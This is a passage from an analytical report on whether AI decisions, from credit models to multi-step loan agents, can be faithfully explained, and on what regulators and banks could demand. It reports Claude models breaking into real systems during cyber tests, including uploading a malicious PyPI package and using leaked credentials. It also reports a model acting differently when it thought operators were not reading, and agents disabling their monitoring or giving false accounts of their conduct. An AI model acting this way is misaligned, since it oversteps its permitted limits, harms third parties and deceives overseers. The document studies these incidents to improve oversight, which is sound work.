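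Another trace showed that a model had made up its reasoning. The researchers gave it a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but the trace showed that it had started from the hint and worked backwards to an intermediate value, 0.8, that would lead there. If a bank could trace every refusal this way, it would know whether its model had first based the refusal on the applicant's postcode and then used their debts to justify it.

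No bank can do that routinely. Barez and colleagues report that detailed methods need a great deal of computing, don't scale to the most advanced models and give results that even experts can find hard to interpret. Most analyse one word or part of a word at a time, while reasoning runs over whole passages. Methods that need less computing give only a coarse picture, or show that an internal signal accompanies an answer without showing that it caused the answer. Researchers understand how a model does a few sums, but that doesn't establish what share of its decisions they could explain this way.

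Cost alone would rule out tracing most decisions. Suppose a trace took an expert two hours at €100 an hour. If, as assumed earlier, 5% of decisions are wrong and a deep explanation gets 30% of those errors corrected, the trace would be worth its €200 cost only if a wrong decision did more than about €13,300 of harm. If half the traces were unreadable, that threshold would double. Some wrong decisions do enough harm to justify a trace, such as those that lead to the loss of a home, but the bank would still need a method that worked on the model it uses.

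Developers could instead build language models that are easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues trained models with most of their internal connections set to zero, which made the remaining circuits easier to find. According to Barez and colleagues, such a model has to be much larger than an ordinary one to perform as well, which is impractical for now. Rudin's claim that simple models need not be less accurate, which was strongest for tabular data, doesn't yet hold for language models.

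### What a regulator could demand

A regulator could already ask for quite a lot, as long as it asks for things that someone can check by running the model.

| Demand | Prediction model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| The data used about the person | Yes | Yes, if the organisation keeps the full prompt |
| The result with corrected data | Yes | Yes, over repeated runs |
| Counterfactuals confirmed by rerunning | Yes | Yes, over repeated runs |
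| Tests for influences the explanation omits | Yes | Yes, for influences someone thinks to test |
| Proof that one explanation is complete | Only for a simple model | No |
| A readable account of the whole calculation | Only for a simple model | No |

A language model may answer differently when it is given the same file twice, so one rerun proves little. If it rejects the applicant in 9 out of 10 runs with the flatmate's missed payment in the file, and in 2 out of 10 without it, the bank has good evidence that the missed payment affected the decision.

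The hint test also adapts well to real decisions. The bank could take 1,000 old applications, change only the postcode and run them again. Suppose 40 decisions change, and the explanation mentions the postcode in 10 of those cases. The 40 changes show that the model uses postcodes, which is the kind of evidence Bordt and colleagues recommend. The 30 explanations that omit the postcode would mislead applicants about its role. A regulator could require such tests before a system is used and after each update. But a good result wouldn't prove that any particular explanation was faithful, and the test would miss any influence nobody thought to vary.

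The regulator could limit cherry-picking by fixing the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group before anyone applies. US credit rules partly do this, although they accept two different comparison groups. As Bordt and colleagues point out, no such choice is uniquely right, and the bank would still choose its model. But it could no longer pick whichever explanation suited it best for each applicant.

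The regulator could also require a plain warning about what an explanation can't show. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a card for each explanation stating what it guarantees, with examples for loan counterfactuals and for SHAP in medical diagnosis. The SHAP card would report how stable the values are and whether they connect to the prediction. They can connect to it only if the inputs don't interact strongly. Such cards might help organisations meet the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act once they apply. The cards would be more useful to a doctor or an auditor than to most applicants.

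Under a graded rule, therefore, a regulator can require more access and testing as the stakes rise, but can't make a complex model's explanation more faithful by asking for a longer one. According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones. If a law requires a complete and faithful account of every grave decision, the organisation will have to use a model simple enough to provide one. Even that may not end the disputes, since Bordt and colleagues knew of no research on how simple models hold up when the organisation that builds them has an interest in the outcome.

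## Whether decisions by AI agents can be explained

The explanations in earlier sections each covered a single output, such as a credit score or a language model's answer. Suppose the bank gives the whole loan application to an AI agent, which reads the applicant's bank statements, requests her credit file, writes to her employer, calculates a score and drafts the refusal letter. None of the agent's 300 steps is the decision by itself. The refusal depends on which records the agent asked for, how it interpreted them and what it did when they conflicted.

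### What changes over 300 steps

The longer a task is, the more likely an agent is to make a mistake somewhere in it. If an agent gets 99.9% of its steps right and never corrects an error, about 26% of its 300-step tasks will contain at least one (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). At 99%, about 95% will. Most of these errors may be harmless, but an early one can invalidate everything that follows. Suppose the agent finds a missed payment at the applicant's address at step 112 and doesn't check whose it was. If it was someone else's, the agent's letter will be based on the wrong person's debt, even if the arithmetic is correct and the letter is clear.

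Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, list this kind of cascade among the main risks of agents. They also describe systems in which specialised agents share the work. One might plan the task and store its results in a shared memory, while another uses them to query an outside database. The agent that writes the refusal may never have received the record that led to it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that explaining one model isn't enough, and that designers should build in ways to trace the whole system, from how it sets its goals to how it evaluates the outcome.

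The stakes can also change while the agent is working. The bank might rate "collect the missing documents" as a low-risk task, since a mistake would only delay the applicant by a few days. But at step 180, the agent notices that she has given two addresses and reports her to a fraud database that other lenders consult. Canada's questionnaire and the EU's list of high-risk uses both rate the system as a whole, so a graded rule for agents would have to rate individual actions too.

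Jankov and Piernot point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often doesn't hold the records it needs. When a bank refuses an applicant, the records may be split among the bank, its software supplier, the cloud company and the developer of the underlying model. Company logs often show what went into an AI service and what came out, but omit the model version, the prompt and the documents it retrieved. Suppliers also update their models, so a system may behave differently months after it passed its tests. If the applicant complains in October about a refusal in April, the bank may be unable to determine which configuration was in use.

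*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes an auditable chain from the source data to the final action and its effects, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. To get such a chain, the bank would probably have to require it in its contracts with suppliers.

### How long the reading takes

Suppose the bank does keep a complete log and asks a loan officer to read it. At 20 seconds a step, the 300 steps in one application take 100 minutes to read. An agent that handles 40 applications a day would create about 67 hours of reading a day, enough work for eight or nine full-time officers. If the officer checked only the five irreversible steps in each application, such as the fraud report, she would need about 67 minutes a day.

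The earlier cost-benefit formula shows when the full reading is worth its extra cost. At €30 an hour, the five-step check costs about €0.83 per application and the full reading €50. Suppose 5% of applications end in a wrong decision, and the short check corrects 10% of those errors while the full reading corrects 30%. The short check is then worthwhile when a wrong decision does more than about €170 of harm, and the full reading is better above about €4,900. But few people could read 300 entries with steady attention. If the full reading corrects no more errors than the short check, it is never worth the extra money.

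Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, make a similar complaint about ChatGPT's agent mode, which displays each action as it happens. They argue that there are too many steps for users to review, and that the display may even make people less willing to oversee the agent. They think users need three kinds of explanation:

- what the agent did, in what order and why, with the name of the sub-agent responsible for each step;
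- what the agent assumed, and where its result is least reliable; and
- how several agents divided the work and settled disagreements.

People need to know how agents worked together because they may take agreement as confirmation, even when the agents all rely on the same source. Participants in the used-car experiment made much the same mistake with two matching verdicts. If a credit agent and a fraud agent both read the same mistaken record, their agreement doesn't confirm that either is right.

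The list of assumptions would be the most useful to our loan officer. If one line recorded the agent's assumption that the missed payment was the applicant's, she would go straight to step 112. But an agent can't list an assumption it never identified as one.

Jang and Sundar propose letting users choose which explanations they see and when, because too much detail can overwhelm them. This is a position paper, so they haven't tested the idea. They have in mind users who gave the agent its task, but our applicant didn't give the bank's agent its task and can't adjust its settings.

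### From influential inputs to faulty steps

Explanation methods like SHAP were built for single predictions. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examined how well they carry over to agents. When a simple model sorted job advertisements into IT and other jobs, the methods gave fairly stable rankings of the words that mattered. The researchers then collected traces from language-model agents, including one that handled 50 airline customer-service tasks. Another model read each trace, without knowing whether the task had succeeded, and marked whether the agent had broken any of six rules, such as choosing a suitable tool or keeping its facts consistent.

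In the airline tasks, the agent losing track of the facts was the clearest sign of failure. This happened in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. The agent succeeded in 38% of runs with this fault and 74% of runs without it. These figures are uncertain because they correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, while the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs than in failed ones, so a broken rule doesn't always explain a failure.

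To apply SHAP to the agent, Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to its six marks and trained a simple model to predict success from them. SHAP could then rank the faults by importance across all runs, but it couldn't show where a particular run had gone wrong. This was almost inevitable, since the marks don't record when anything happened, but it still matters in practice. The applicant needs to hear about step 112, and it won't help her to learn that agents often fail by losing track of facts.

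Chaduvula and colleagues call an agent's written reasoning necessary but insufficient, because it can differ from what drove the agent's actions. They propose packaging each explanation with the evidence behind it and the results of checks, such as whether the agent acts the same way when someone replays the task.

### Comparing what the agent settled with what it knew

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, offer the most developed method for turning a log into an explanation. It works in five stages:

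1. Software converts the log into a standard list of actions and results.
2. The method splits the agent's goal into small requirements that someone could check separately.
3. At each step, a language model proposes whether the agent is treating each requirement as settled, judging by what it does next, and whether the log contains evidence for it. Each claim that something is settled or supported has to cite specific entries.
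4. A fixed program discards claims with missing or unsuitable citations, then compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence that remains.
5. A language model turns the resulting report into plain prose, using nothing outside the report.

The method separates the agent's own notes and inputs from the results that outside tools return. It reports a mismatch when the agent treats a requirement as settled without evidence of either kind, or as still open when it already has such evidence.

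In the loan example, a mismatch might arise over the requirement to establish that a missed payment is the applicant's own. At step 112, the agent retrieves a record of a missed payment at her address, with no name on it. At step 113, it deducts ten points from her score. The deduction shows that the agent is treating the payment as hers, but nothing in its notes or in the record establishes that it is. The method would label the requirement "Ungrounded" and point to the entries involved, so the loan officer could go directly to the problem.

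A small difference in the log could hide the same mistake.

| What the log contains | Label | Warning? |
|---|---|---|
| A record with no name | Ungrounded | Yes |
| The same record, plus the agent's note that the payment is hers | Self Grounded | No |
| A record that gives her name by mistake | Externally Grounded | No |

The method raises no warning in the second and third cases because it compares behaviour with recorded evidence and doesn't judge whether that evidence is true. An agent's decision may therefore look better supported if the agent writes down its guess before acting on it. A bank could partly fix this by treating "Self Grounded" as a warning whenever the requirement is a fact about a person.

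Vineis and colleagues ran the method on 548 traces of agents answering research questions. For 32 of them, covering 12 questions, a human annotator built the same kind of report by hand. The method's reports matched 82% of the entries in the handmade ones on average, counting any discrepancy as an error. When the same language model filled in the whole report from a single prompt, it matched only 6%. The method's score varied from 90% for one agent to 64% for another. The lower-scoring agent's logs mostly recorded internal reasoning, without explicit tool calls, which may be one reason for the difference.

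The study also tested a simpler alternative, asking a language model to summarise the log. Human raters found 73% of these summaries reasonably complete but judged 46% unfaithful to the log. Among the summaries rated by both the humans and an AI grader, the grader approved the overall quality of 83%, while the humans approved 22%. A bank that had one model summarise its logs and another check the summaries could easily send out plausible but wrong explanations. The humans approved 97% of the explanations from the full method.

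The agents in this study answered questions with well-defined answers, and no one's loan depended on the results. The method also can't show what in the model caused an agent to act, because a trace shows only what the agent did and what information it had. Better engineering won't remove this limit. The report could show that the agent deducted ten points without confirming whose payment it was, but not whether the applicant's foreign surname had made the agent less careful.

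### Explaining an agent after something goes wrong

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a long attempt to explain the behaviour of its agents. Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model was supposed to break into a practice target and retrieve a secret. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

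Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covered three of the incidents in July. At the time, the company thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, and that the models had attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of a simulation. The models' written reasoning regularly described the internet as simulated. In September, Anthropic said it should not have drawn such firm conclusions about the models' beliefs from the models' statements alone.

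The incident that worries the company most involved Claude Mythos 5, which took nearly 1,900 actions. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. The log shows all of this, but it was harder to find out why the model did it.

Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way only about 1% of the time. Inserting questions partway through the log helped little, because the answers depended on the wording. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators would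 not read.

The stronger evidence came from editing the log and rerunning the model from the edited point. Anthropic added clearer signs that the internet was real, shortly before the point where the model committed to uploading the package. The share of reruns in which the model's reasoning included the possibility that the target was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model took actions outside the test about 45% of the time with or without those signs. Its stated belief in a simulation therefore probably did not determine its behaviour at that point. Adding an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, although in 22% of those reruns the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

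Reruns also helped to explain the incident with Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a company even though its reasoning described the company as real.

| Change to the log | Reruns in which the model still accessed the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | About 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | About 23% |
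| A direct note to the model that access was prohibited | 0% |

This counterfactual explanation of an agent suggests that apparent permission mattered far more than whether the company was real. The model's own answers were less dependable. When Anthropic asked whether the model had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when then asked who had granted the authorisation, it always answered that it had none.

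Reruns have weaknesses too. They can't recreate the original systems exactly, and in the longer ones another Claude model had to invent the tools' responses. Anthropic also used tools that interpret the model's internal activity. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning called the environment simulated, one of these tools gave a sign that the environment was real. But the tool's output can be made up, so Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Anthropic also looked for a single root cause in the model's training and found none.

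Newer models may describe their own reasoning more accurately. When Anthropic inserted questions into the same logs, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 acknowledged at or near 100% of the time that the logged reasoning was biased, compared with about 23% for Mythos 5 on its own log. However, bias is probably easier to admit in another model's work, and Anthropic notes that the newer models might answer differently about their own.

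Anthropic had the full logs, the model's internals and its training records, but the first explanation it published was mistaken and a later one was partial. It was also investigating its own product, although it has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR. A bank that buys an agent from a supplier would have much less information. The bank couldn't safely rely on the agent's own account either. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent gave a user a false account of its own conduct, which the company can't yet satisfactorily explain.

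### How much a bank could faithfully explain

This record doesn't show that faithful explanations of agents are infeasible. With a full log, the bank can report accurately what its agent did. With a method like the one Vineis and colleagues tested, it can report what evidence the agent had for each point, though with some errors. It can also rerun the agent from step 112 without the missed payment, perhaps 20 times, to see how often the agent still refuses. To do this, the bank needs saved responses from outside tools, since those tools may now return something different. The bank can't tell what inside the model led the agent to skip the check.

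The bank can still tell the applicant something useful. It could write, "We counted a missed payment at your address without confirming that it was yours. When we removed it, our system approved your loan in 18 of 20 reruns." That explanation is short, specific and faithful, and anyone with access to the agent can check it. A law that required the full cause of all 300 steps would demand an explanation that no bank can produce and few applicants could use.

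### What could stand in for an explanation

Even a good explanation comes after the agent has acted, so the bank could also use other safeguards. These take different amounts of staff time for 40 applications a day. The figures are based on two minutes to read a plan and 20 seconds to approve a step.

| Safeguard | Staff time per day | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full logs | Almost none until someone complains | Harm that happens before anyone reads them |
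| A plan stated in advance | 80 minutes | Whatever the agent does after leaving the plan |
| Approval of irreversible steps | 67 minutes | Earlier errors, and steps that nobody listed |
| A human makes the decision | As long as the decision takes | Mistakes in the material the agent gathered |

Logs take few resources to keep and make every later explanation possible, but they don't prevent anything by themselves. Automatic monitors can read them much faster than people can. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the kinds of behaviour seen in its incidents. Separate monitors that review models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they classified the environment as simulated on the basis of that reasoning. Monitors therefore need to assess what the agent did separately from what it wrote.

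A plan gives the loan officer perhaps ten lines to read instead of 300 entries. Jang and Sundar recommend showing the plan before the agent starts, especially when poor execution would be costly, so that people can correct misunderstandings. Plans are least useful when something unexpected happens. In another of Anthropic's incidents, the practice target shut down automatically partway through the task, and the model searched for it on the public internet and broke into unrelated systems. A plan is unlikely to have covered that, so the bank would also have to make the agent stop and ask whenever it leaves the plan.

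Stating the limits once at the start may not be enough either. In reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells companies that build on its models to keep human approval for consequential actions, because OpenAI's own monitoring can miss problems and doesn't cover every type of request. OpenAI also warns that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo it. If the monitor blocks a task, the company should preserve the relevant records and have the person responsible compare the agent's actions with the intended work. These rules let people check an agent's work through records and human review, without depending on the agent's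 own account.

But twenty seconds may be too short for a useful approval. A request at step 180 to file a fraud report may look reasonable to an officer who sees only that step. If each request also showed the supporting evidence and she spent two minutes on it, the 200 daily checks would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. That is close to a full-time job, but a tenth of the time needed to read everything.

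Someone also has to list the irreversible steps in advance. Mythos 5 reached PyPI through many smaller actions, such as registering email accounts, and the list might easily leave out such actions. The list should include sending personal data to an outside service, because nobody can take the data back.

An agent also needs a way to give up. Anthropic reran the incident with the vanished target after adding an instruction that let the model end the task, with a valid justification, if its environment had failed. In every rerun, the model ended the task within four turns of finding the target gone. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task when it could no longer reach its target, but a configuration mistake kept the command from working. It tried to abort seven more times, and in the meantime broke into someone else's machine.

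The bank can also keep the decision for itself. It might let the agent gather documents, ask the applicant to confirm the facts, and put them into the three-input formula. She could then say that the missed payment wasn't hers before it counted against her, and anyone could follow the calculation. The bank would lose some of the speed it wanted from the agent, which is easier to justify for a mortgage than for a £500 holiday loan, where a log and a working appeal may be enough. Even an agent that only gathers documents needs limits, because it could still file the fraud report at step 180.
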